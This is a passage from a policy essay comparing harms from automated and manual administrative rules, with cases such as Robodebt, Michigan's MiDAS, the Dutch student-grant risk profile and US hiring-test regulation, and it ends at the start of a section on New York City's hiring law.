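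In December 2020, OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. It couldn't recall the survey, and some communities kept using it. Communities had by then used the paper form for seven years to help decide who got housing, and no regulator had been responsible for checking whether it worked.

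## Cases in which a rule moved from staff to software

The VI-SPDAT spread as a paper form, so its history is not evidence of what a computer would have added. Australia's Robodebt scheme allows that comparison, because for about a year staff applied almost the same rule that software later applied. In Michigan, a computer made some fraud findings alone and staff helped make others during the same two years. Cases from Arkansas, Idaho and the Netherlands offer less clear comparisons, but they help to separate harm caused by a rule from harm caused by automation.

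### How averaging creates a false debt

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight, so earnings in one fortnight reduce the benefit for that fortnight only. But employers usually report a single figure to the tax office for the whole period of employment, which may be a full year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided this figure evenly over the fortnights, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared for a fortnight, the department asked them to disprove the difference and demanded money back if they didn't.

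Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the tax year, earns A$13,000 and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and spends the second half on benefit. She truthfully reports no earnings and gets the full A$600 each fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 13 working fortnights | $1,000 | $500 |
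| Earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Correct benefit in each fortnight on benefit | $600 | $400 |
| Total overpaid | $0 | $2,600 |

The department could also add a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $2,860.

Averaging is harmless if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been harmless here if the employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers could report just the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the method for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

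In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng call Robodebt an "AI system", under a definition that includes systems as simple as binary logic. But the step that created the false debts was a division by 26, which a clerk could do by hand.

### The same rule in the hands of staff

The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Glenn's report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), describes how the work changed.

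| Period | Who handled the cases | Cases in a year | If the claimant sent no payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Compliance officers | About 20,000 | The officer asked the employer, and averaged only as a last resort |
| From July 2015 | Compliance officers | 100,000 | The officer averaged the tax figure |
| 2016–17 | Mostly software | 783,000 planned | The software averaged the tax figure |

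The rule changed first, in July 2015. Officers stopped writing to employers, and averaging, previously a last resort, became the normal response when people did not reply. This change alone let the department handle five times as many cases while staff still did the calculations. Software then took over the calculations, which was meant to increase the volume almost eightfold again. By late 2016, the system was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases officers used to investigate in a year.

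In an earlier pilot, only about 40% of people got in touch after the first letter. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. If the same share applied to the 100,000 cases that staff handled, they produced about 60,000 doubtful debts by hand. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the harm began before the software was introduced. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the later inquiries into officials' conduct, also counts the manual programme as part of Robodebt.

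By 27 January 2017, about four months after the software's full launch, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. They made up 76% of everyone who had been through the online system, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The staff and the software can't be compared exactly, because officers had worked through the higher-risk cases first, which left the software with more people who owed nothing. The manual process also put anyone who responded in touch with an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The online version left claimants to enter the figures themselves, and until January 2017 the first letter gave no telephone number. Officials had deliberately left out the compliance team's number to push people online. So some of the apparent effect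 of automation came from a decision to save on staff, although the software made that decision possible.

### What the software added besides volume

Some faults did come from the software. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could also count the same wages twice if the employer's name didn't match, for instance when a claimant had written "Maccas" for McDonald's. Under the old process, an officer could have cleared this up with a phone call or a search of the business register.

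Officers could no longer be relied on to catch such mistakes. A worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist in January 2017 that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. But staff hadn't been able to stop the rule during the manual phase either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about averaged income with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She noticed the problem, as opponents of covering hand-run procedures expect a sensible clerk to do, but the department went ahead anyway.

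The Ombudsman's report describes the case of a woman it calls Ms C. In 2013 she was studying and working casually for several employers, and her pay varied. In 2016 the online system calculated that she owed $4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment, but one employer had closed and another had archived its records. A debt collector demanded the full amount while she was still disputing it. In January 2017, a manual reassessment using her payslips and other evidence reduced the debt to $507.55. By then she had told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

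The debt was corrected because she sent evidence of her actual pay, not because a person was checking the machine. If she had sent nothing, an officer following the 2015 instructions would also have averaged her income.

Glenn was also reassured that the department raised no debt in about 20% of cases after contacting the claimant, much as it had under the old manual process. This similarity is weak evidence of accuracy. An officer who got no reply under the old process had to look for the facts elsewhere, whereas the new process raised a debt when the claimant did not reply. The 80% of cases that ended in a debt therefore included people who had moved house and never saw the letter, even though the department had not proved that they owed anything.

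Sheehy and Ng propose that software should be free to grant benefits but that a human administrator should review every decision against a claimant. That would have slowed Robodebt greatly, but it would not have made the debts correct unless the reviewer also had to establish what the person earned in each fortnight. That duty concerns the procedure, and it was just as necessary when staff ran it.

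### Why nobody stopped it for four years

Averaging income was unlawful whether staff or software applied it, because the Social Security Act required the department to use actual fortnightly income. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned about this in 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

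The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the six officials it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions can't be used in a criminal court.

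The deception led Glenn to accept, in his April 2017 report, that the system's rules accurately captured the law, and ministers went on citing the report against their critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, set aside a number of debts based on averaged income. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The scheme ended in November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence of steady earnings.

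None of these failures depended on a computer. An ombudsman whom officials mislead about a rule will probably approve it on paper too.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had by then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and written off another $1.751 billion. It had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the wider package of welfare measures, which was mostly Robodebt.

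Compensation took longer. The government distributed about $112 million in 2022 under a first class action settlement, which SBS notes was reached before the Royal Commission uncovered its evidence. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million to settle an appeal. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of $3,800 each, and puts the programme's total cost to the government above $2.4 billion.

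The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended two reforms specific to automation. It said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations and published business rules, and a body with the power to audit those decisions. As worded, neither reform would have covered the year in which officers averaged incomes by hand. Other recommendations apply to any scheme, such as attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions and requiring departments to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place.

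### A smaller error that lasted thirty years

The same benefits agency used another unlawful method for much longer. Payslips often covered parts of two benefit fortnights without showing what the person had earned each day. Staff reviewing a claim spread the pay evenly across the days, so some of it could be counted in the wrong fortnight. Officials called this income apportionment. Unlike Robodebt, it started from evidence of what an employer had paid and when.

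The errors were usually small. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, from the Australian Parliamentary Library, gives the example of a casual worker whose pay periods overlap two benefit fortnights. She was entitled to $526.50 over the four weeks. Apportioning her pay gives $463.80, so a review would have wrongly found an overpayment of $62.70.

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts held by about 3 million people, going back to at least the early 1990s. The agency checked a sample of 970 debts and found signs of the method in about 63%. If that share holds for the rest, the method affected roughly 3.5 million debts. The median change after recalculation was less than $100, and a third of the debts went up.

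These figures complicate the argument that because staff work slowly, a bad rule does much less harm when they apply it. Income apportionment reached far more people than Robodebt, though over a longer time. It did much less damage to most of them because the rule was less wrong. Officers used a program to calculate debts, but they gathered the payslips and reviewed people's claims one by one.

Speed also affects how soon anyone notices an error. Newspapers were full of reports of false Robodebts within about three months of the full launch. Income apportionment continued for some thirty years before a senator questioned it in October 2020, and Anderson (2023) complains in *Lessons in lawfulness* that the agency then took more than two years to tell the Ombudsman. A person who owes an extra $62.70 has little reason to hire a lawyer, and nobody can see the pattern from a single case. An audit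 of a few hundred files could have found the pattern in any of those years.

The remedy also differed. Parliament made income apportionment lawful retrospectively, through a law that took effect on 5 December 2025. The agency, now called Services Australia (2026), will not recalculate the old debts, but people with an affected debt from 2003 to 2020 can apply for a payment of up to $600.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

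In October 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. For nearly two years, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud and set the penalty without anyone looking at the case. Some cases dated as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The figure became famous, and the state reassigned the agency's director, Associated Press (2017) reported.

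The computer flagged about 28,000 cases in which staff also had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 of them. The agency reversed the fraud determination in 6,872, or 47.5%.

The error rate was half as high in cases with human involvement, but this comparison does not justify crediting staff with the whole difference. Staff did not handle a random sample of cases, and the ones they handled may have been stronger or more complicated. The two reviews may also have differed in strictness.

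The high rate even with staff involved is easier to explain. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout his claim and hidden it. Robodebt involved the same error, but it averaged income over a longer period and led to a less serious accusation.

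About 4,950 of the 14,454 findings were reversed because of averaging. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13%. The rule therefore accounts for most of the errors that got past staff, who apparently let it through thousands of times. Some of these claimants may have been working, since the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. Even so, the agency had accused them of fraud on evidence that couldn't establish it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

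Other errors came from the computer comparing numbers without accounting for how they had been calculated. One woman's part-time employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, Northern Express reports. A clerk comparing the two sets of figures might well have seen that they added up to the same total.

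The agency stopped fully automatic findings in August 2015 and said that trained staff would make them instead. A lawyer for claimants, John Philo, still disputed this the following spring, according to Michigan Public (2016). Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff reviewed a case or just clicked to approve it, so a rule that only requires "staff involvement" is hard to enforce. Such a rule also wouldn't have changed the averaging in Michigan.

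### Formulas for home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas changed its rule for allotting home care at the same time as it moved the decision from nurses to software. Nurses used to visit disabled and elderly people and decide, largely by judgment, how many hours of home care the state would pay for. From 2016, nurses still asked people questions about their needs, but a program used the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

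Much of the harm came from the formula, which would have cut care hours even if a nurse had applied it from a printed chart. Some came from the software, where a coding error mishandled cerebral palsy and reduced care for hundreds of people. Nobody whose care was cut could have worked out which was responsible. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices didn't explain the cuts adequately. State courts then blocked the formula because the agency hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state would have had to explain the cuts and notify the public even if nurses had used a printed chart.

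Idaho used a formula, run in a spreadsheet, to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and families asked why, officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered them to hand it over, it turned out that they had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records they had meant to use, because entries were missing or implausible. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the budget tool was arbitrary and that the notices failed to give people a fair chance to challenge their budgets.

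None of the harm in the Idaho case seems to have depended on the machine. Weights based on bad data produce the same wrong budget on a pocket calculator, and an agency can keep a paper formula secret too. The constitutional right to due process covered the spreadsheet, and no one had to decide whether it was AI.

### Three factors and a student grant

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education, or whose address was close to their parents' home. Officials had picked these three factors without machine learning. Staff then chose which high scorers to visit.

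Each factor has some logic. A student who claims to rent a room two streets from her parents is a more plausible suspect than one who has moved across the country. But students with a migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their families, so inspectors visited them far more often. After journalists exposed the pattern in 2023, the agency stopped using the profile. The Dutch data protection authority found it discriminatory, and in November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

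The discrimination came from the factors the officials chose. An inspector using a map and a list of schools, without a computer, would have visited many of the same homes. Software made it practical each year to score every student receiving the larger grant, and it may have made the selection look more objective than it was. Yet such a simple filter probably falls outside the EU's AI Act.

### A trained model against caseworkers

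Court cases, scandals and compensation schemes can't show how often automation goes wrong, because an agency that moves a sound rule into software and pays everyone correctly doesn't prompt a public inquiry. They are probably unrepresentative of manual rules too. A computer system leaves a record of every case and has a name that newspapers can print, while a manual rule that costs people $60 at a time may never be discovered. Robodebt, MiDAS and the DUO profile therefore don't show whether software or staff do more harm overall.

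Amsterdam produced a better kind of evidence by testing a model before adopting it. The city's caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to investigate more closely. The city trained a model called Smart Check on past investigations to make the same choice. The developers left out nationality and gender and chose a type of model that people could inspect. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data until the gap had largely gone.

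In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and it was not clearly better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city dropped the model that November.

The results came from one short pilot, and the bias figures depend on small groups of applicants. They also don't prove that the caseworkers were fair. The model had learned its first bias from investigations by people, which suggests that the old selection may have had a similar problem. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, caseworkers went back to choosing which applicants to investigate, and the AI Act doesn't require the city to test how they choose.

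## Oversight regimes that apply whether or not a machine is used

US employment law has covered methods of choosing staff for half a century, whether a person or a machine applies them. If a method rejects one group far more often than another, the employer may have to show that it is related to the job. The method can be a computer test, a paper test or a supervisor's opinion of the candidates. Similarly broad rules, some much weaker than others, cover lending, disability benefits, child support, airport screening and kidney transplants.

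### Hiring tests since Griggs

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black employees at one of its plants in the lowest-paid department. The company introduced a written test on the day in 1965 that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It also required a high school diploma, although white employees hired before these requirements were doing the better jobs well without one. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

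In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the trial judge had found no intent to discriminate. The Court held that a requirement excluding Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants must be related to the work, whatever the employer intended.

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 turned this principle into instructions. Their main requirement is that employers validate or change any selection procedure that has an adverse impact, usually measured by the four-fifths rule. Informal judgment counts as a procedure too. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Black employee had applied for four promotions, and each time supervisors with no written criteria chose a white candidate. The Supreme Court held that she could challenge the effects of their judgments just as she could challenge the effects of a test.

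Validation has shown that some professional-looking tests were invalid. Bryant and Siegel (2019) discuss an aptitude test developed by AT&T, which a federal court found invalid and discriminatory when used to hire Latinos. They also examine how to keep chance results from passing as evidence. If an employer compares a worthless test with 20 independent measures of job performance, and accepts any link that luck would produce only 5% of the time, the chance of finding at least one such link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The employer could then make the test look useful by reporting only its best result.

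However, the guidelines don't require validation where a procedure has no adverse impact, so an employer can keep using a useless personality quiz indefinitely if it rejects every group at the same rate.

Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, says *Griggs* almost paralysed employment testing in the short term, though it also made psychologists study bias and validity more seriously. The short-term effect gives some support to the fear that oversight drives organisations away from formal procedures.

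### The federal aptitude test and race-adjusted scores

State employment offices used a federal test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), to help decide which applicants to refer to employers. By 1980 the US Employment Service had concluded from its research that the test was useful for predicting performance in almost every job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored about half a standard deviation below them. Gottfredson says the Service feared that these gaps would deter employers from using the test.

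The Service decided to rank applicants only against people of the same group. Staff could look up a raw score in one of three conversion tables, for Black, Hispanic and all other applicants. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Offices then referred people in order of percentile. The practice began in 1981 with little publicity and spread to 38 states. When the Justice Department found out, it threatened to sue. In 1986 the Service agreed not to expand the practice until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

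In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989), the committee put the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at 0.30, so the scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. It illustrated the consequences with a group of 136 employed carpenters, using arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for doing the job well.

| Result | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
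|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed | 11 | 24 |

Among the carpenters who passed the test, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor workers, so by that measure the test was too generous to Black applicants. But it failed 50% of the good Black carpenters and only 15% of the good white ones, so by that measure it was too harsh on Black applicants. Critics and defenders of the COMPAS software later had much the same argument.

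The committee thought good Black workers shouldn't bear more of the errors of a weak test, and it recommended adjusting scores in some way. One option was to remove a share of the gap between the groups' averages:

share removed = 1 − *r*²

Here *r* is the correlation between scores and job performance. When *r* is 0.30, the adjustment removes 91% of the gap. The adjustment shrinks as the test gets more accurate, from the whole gap when *r* is 0 to none of it when *r* is 1.

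Gottfredson calls this a political choice presented as science. She reworked the carpenters' results so that good Black workers would pass about as often as good white ones. The number of good Black carpenters passing would rise from eight to 14 out of 16, but the number of poor ones passing would also rise, from five to 17 out of 29. She also points out that the adjustment would mostly help high-scoring Black applicants, because offices referred people from the top of the list. She is right that the data can't settle which of the two ideas of fairness to use. But leaving the scores alone is also a choice, and it means good Black workers fail more often than good white ones.

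The committee was concerned about what employers knew. Offices reported each applicant's percentile within a group without naming the group, so a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 could both appear as 70. An employer might easily have assumed that they had done equally well on the test.

In 1990 the Labor Department proposed suspending the GATB for two years. The next year, Congress banned employers and referral agencies from adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Legislators had to decide what was fair, because validation had measured only how well the test predicted performance. They might have decided years earlier if the Service had published its conversion tables.

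### The 2026 reversal

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The office would allow liability for unequal effects only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination. Under its reading, courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job. An applicant would have to prove which practice caused the unequal effect and identify an alternative that works equally well and costs no more.

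It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it. It cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination. The GATB is perhaps an even better example, since a federal agency adjusted scores by race so that employers would not have to choose between a useful test and a racially balanced workforce.

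The Office also objects to the documentation requirements, which it says typical employers can't make sense of. It counts 34 "essential" items for a study comparing scores with job performance, 19 for a study of a test's content and 25 for a study of the trait it measures.

A group of former EEOC leaders replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their statement. They point out that Title VII has always banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They say the Office gives no evidence that the law pressures employers to hire by race, and that it relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also warn that employers could start using untested screening tools, including AI.

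The presumption that tests are job-related is the weakest part of the Office's case. AT&T's test might well have been upheld under that presumption, although a court that examined the evidence found the test invalid. The argument about pressure is stronger, but Congress already dealt with part of that problem in 1991, when it banned score adjustments and kept the duty to justify tests with unequal effects. Regulators could shorten the list of required paperwork without giving up validation.

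Agencies have acted without waiting for a court to settle the dispute. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures. OPM issued the change as an interim final rule, which took effect first and gave the public 60 days to comment afterwards. The Labor Department repealed the contractor regulations that included the guidelines, effective 26 October, HR Daily Advisor reports. That month the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

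The EEOC's version of the guidelines is still in place. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to withdraw the validation framework by final rule in November, effective January 2027. A separate proposal, which requires public comment, covers the record-keeping duties. Law360 reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December.

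Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Rejected applicants could still sue, and employers would still have to justify tests with unequal effects, but without the official method that courts have long accepted. Applicants can expect little help from the EEOC, which has already stopped enforcing such claims, according to National Law Review. Mondaq mentions a directive to close all such complaints by September 2025.

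The agency is also giving up its best source of data. In July it proposed in the Federal Register to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. On 8 December the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that some companies had used the figures to favour particular groups, and that investigators can still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Subpoenas help once investigators suspect an employer, but investigators had often used the reports to decide which employers to look at first.

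When one general law covers interviews, paper tests and AI screening, weakening it reduces oversight of all three. Meanwhile, more states and cities are requiring bias audits for automated hiring tools. An applicant rejected by software may soon have more protection than one rejected by a manager using the same criteria.

### Credit scores and loan officers

US credit law gives lenders a reason to validate their formulas. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in every part of a credit transaction, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, separates statistically sound scoring systems from all other methods, which it calls "judgmental". A scoring system qualifies as sound only if it is based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants and the lender validates it and periodically revalidates it. It doesn't have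 to run on a computer, so an actuarial table applied by hand can qualify. If managers invented the points in a table, the system is judgmental even when a computer applies it.

Under Regulation B, a lender with a qualifying system may score applicants on age, as long as age doesn't count against anyone 62 or over. A lender with a judgmental system has to show how age is relevant to a specific part of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. The regulation therefore gives more freedom to a lender with a tested formula, and doesn't penalise it for writing its rules down.

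Both kinds of lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Saying that someone failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The law is less effective at exposing racial gaps. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages, so neither lenders nor regulators can easily check car loans or credit cards for unequal results. For a 2007 study ordered by Congress, Federal Reserve researchers obtained data on race by matching about 300,000 credit records with Social Security data. They found that credit scores predicted repayment within every major racial group. But recent immigrants repaid somewhat better than their scores implied, probably because they had short credit histories in the United States.

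Regulators have also been retreating in credit. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove liability for unequal effects from Regulation B. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on that liability.

### The disability grid

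The Social Security Administration has used a grid since 1979 to decide many claims for disability benefits. An official works out how much physical exertion a claimant can still manage, then uses the grid to look up the result for her age, education and work experience, which is either "disabled" or "not disabled". A high school graduate who has done only unskilled work and can now manage only sedentary jobs is generally not disabled at 49 but disabled at 50. Officials must not apply the age limits mechanically if a claimant is within a few months of the next age category.

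Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, lost her claim under the grid. An appeals court held that the agency had to name particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The Court reasoned that whether the national economy contains enough jobs of a certain kind does not depend on the claimant, so the agency could settle that question once in a published rule. Campbell still had a right to a hearing on what she herself could do. The Court also noted that the old system, in which vocational experts testified case by case, had treated similar claimants differently.

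The ruling protected the individual hearing, but nothing required the agency to keep the grid up to date. The grid relies on job counts from the 1970s, including its count of about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations. When a claimant's limitations don't fit the grid, as with many mental illnesses, officials usually consult a vocational expert. For decades these experts relied on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department last revised in 1991. Most of its entries date from 1977.

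The Washington Post reported in 2022 that the Social Security Administration was denying disability benefits to people because they could supposedly work as nut sorters or dowel inspectors. In June 2024 the agency stopped using 114 occupations from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to deny claims. Until then, a claimant could prove everything she said about her health and still be denied because of a job that hardly existed any more. Appeals were a poor way to find this error because each judge saw one claimant and one or two job titles at a time.

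### Child support formulas

Under the Family Support Act of 1988, courts must presume that the child support amount given by the state's formula is correct, and a judge who departs from it has to explain why on the record. The Act also requires each state to review its formula at least every four years.

Most states start a child support calculation with the parents' combined income. A state table gives the cost of raising a child at that income, and the parents split the cost in proportion to what each earns. If a father earns $3,000 a month, a mother earns $2,000, and the table puts the cost of one child at $1,000, the father's share is 60%. If the child lives with the mother, he pays her $600. An error in the table affects every family whose payment is based on that figure.

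Federal rules require a state to consider evidence on the cost of raising children and to examine a sample of cases to see how often courts depart from its child support formula.

A state can review a formula without updating it. Virginia's legislators left its main table of child support amounts largely unchanged from 1988 to 2014, even though state law called for regular reviews. Consumer prices doubled in that time. Rising incomes moved many families to higher rows of the table, but the amounts in those rows still reflected old costs. The federal government can withhold money from a state that breaks the rules, but this would hurt the families who depend on the state's child support office. Since 2016, federal rules have required states to publish their reviews online with the date of the next one, so parents can at least see when a review is overdue.

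### Scoring passengers by their behaviour

No law required the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to validate its behaviour scores before using them. Under a programme called SPOT, which the TSA expanded nationwide from 2007, officers watched airport passengers for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign was worth points, and passengers with high totals got extra screening. One sign was exaggerated yawning, and officers had to decide for themselves what counted as exaggerated.

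The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed SPOT because the programme spent public money. In 2010 GAO found that TSA had deployed it nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for it. TSA's parent department published a study the next year that found SPOT much better than random selection at picking out high-risk passengers, but GAO found serious flaws in the study's design.

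By 2013 the programme had cost about $900 million. GAO reviewed research covering more than 400 studies, which showed that people detect deception from behaviour only slightly better than chance, if at all. GAO also found that officers at some airports referred passengers for screening much more often than officers at others. It advised limiting the programme's funding until TSA had better evidence.

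TSA shortened the list to 36 signs and gave GAO 178 sources in support of them. In 2017 GAO reported that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for the signs, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid support. Most of the sources were news articles and opinion pieces. TSA cut the number of specialised officers and moved the rest into ordinary screening jobs, but it continued to use behaviour detection. GAO had found the basic problem within three years of the national rollout, but it could only make recommendations.

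### Removing race from the kidney formula

Transplant officials had more power over another formula. Doctors use a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 version of the formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its designers added this multiplier because Black participants in their research had better measured kidney function, on average, than other people with the same blood test result.

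US patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A patient who scored 18 could qualify, but the multiplier for Black patients raised that score to 20.9, so a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

In 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended a new formula that leaves out race. In the study that introduced the formula, its results were typically 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 units too high for everyone else. The task force accepted these errors partly because race is a crude category, and two people whom a clinic records as Black may have little in common biologically.

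The network that manages the national transplant list under a federal contract banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function for its purposes in July 2022. It also took the unusual step of correcting waiting times retroactively. From January 2023, hospitals had a year to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a formula without race and to apply for the waiting time they had missed. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received an average credit of about two years.

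The correction still came late, since an earlier formula had included a race multiplier as far back as 1999. The 2024 federal health rule on patient care tools should help hospitals find similar factors sooner.

### Why some regimes corrected mistakes and others didn't

The kidney correction worked because the transplant network could see the formula, had a record for every patient on the list and had the authority to change both the rule and patients' places in the queue. Few other overseers have had all three. GAO could see SPOT's weaknesses but couldn't stop the programme. Credit regulators have power over lenders but mostly lack data on race. The US Sentencing Commission had excellent records of crack cocaine cases, but Congress overruled it.

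Cost also seems to matter, because one network could correct one formula for everyone, while thousands of employers must each validate their own tests, often with few workers to study. Shared validation would make more sense where many organisations use the same procedure, as many did the VI-SPDAT housing survey.

A timetable helps only if it leads to a decision. Virginia could defeat the purpose of a review by leaving its table unchanged, and Social Security had no deadline for replacing its list of jobs. Lawmakers could instead require an agency to renew a table publicly every few years, using current evidence, or lose the right to rely on it automatically. The agency would then bear some of the consequences of keeping an old figure, which now fall almost entirely on the people it scores.

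## How AI-specific rules have worked, and other ways to set their scope

Laws that cover only decisions made with machines are much newer than US employment law, but auditors and researchers have examined a few of them. One of the best documented applies to employers in New York City, and another applies to Canada's federal government. In both cases, outsiders have struggled to find out which systems the rules cover.

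### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial products.

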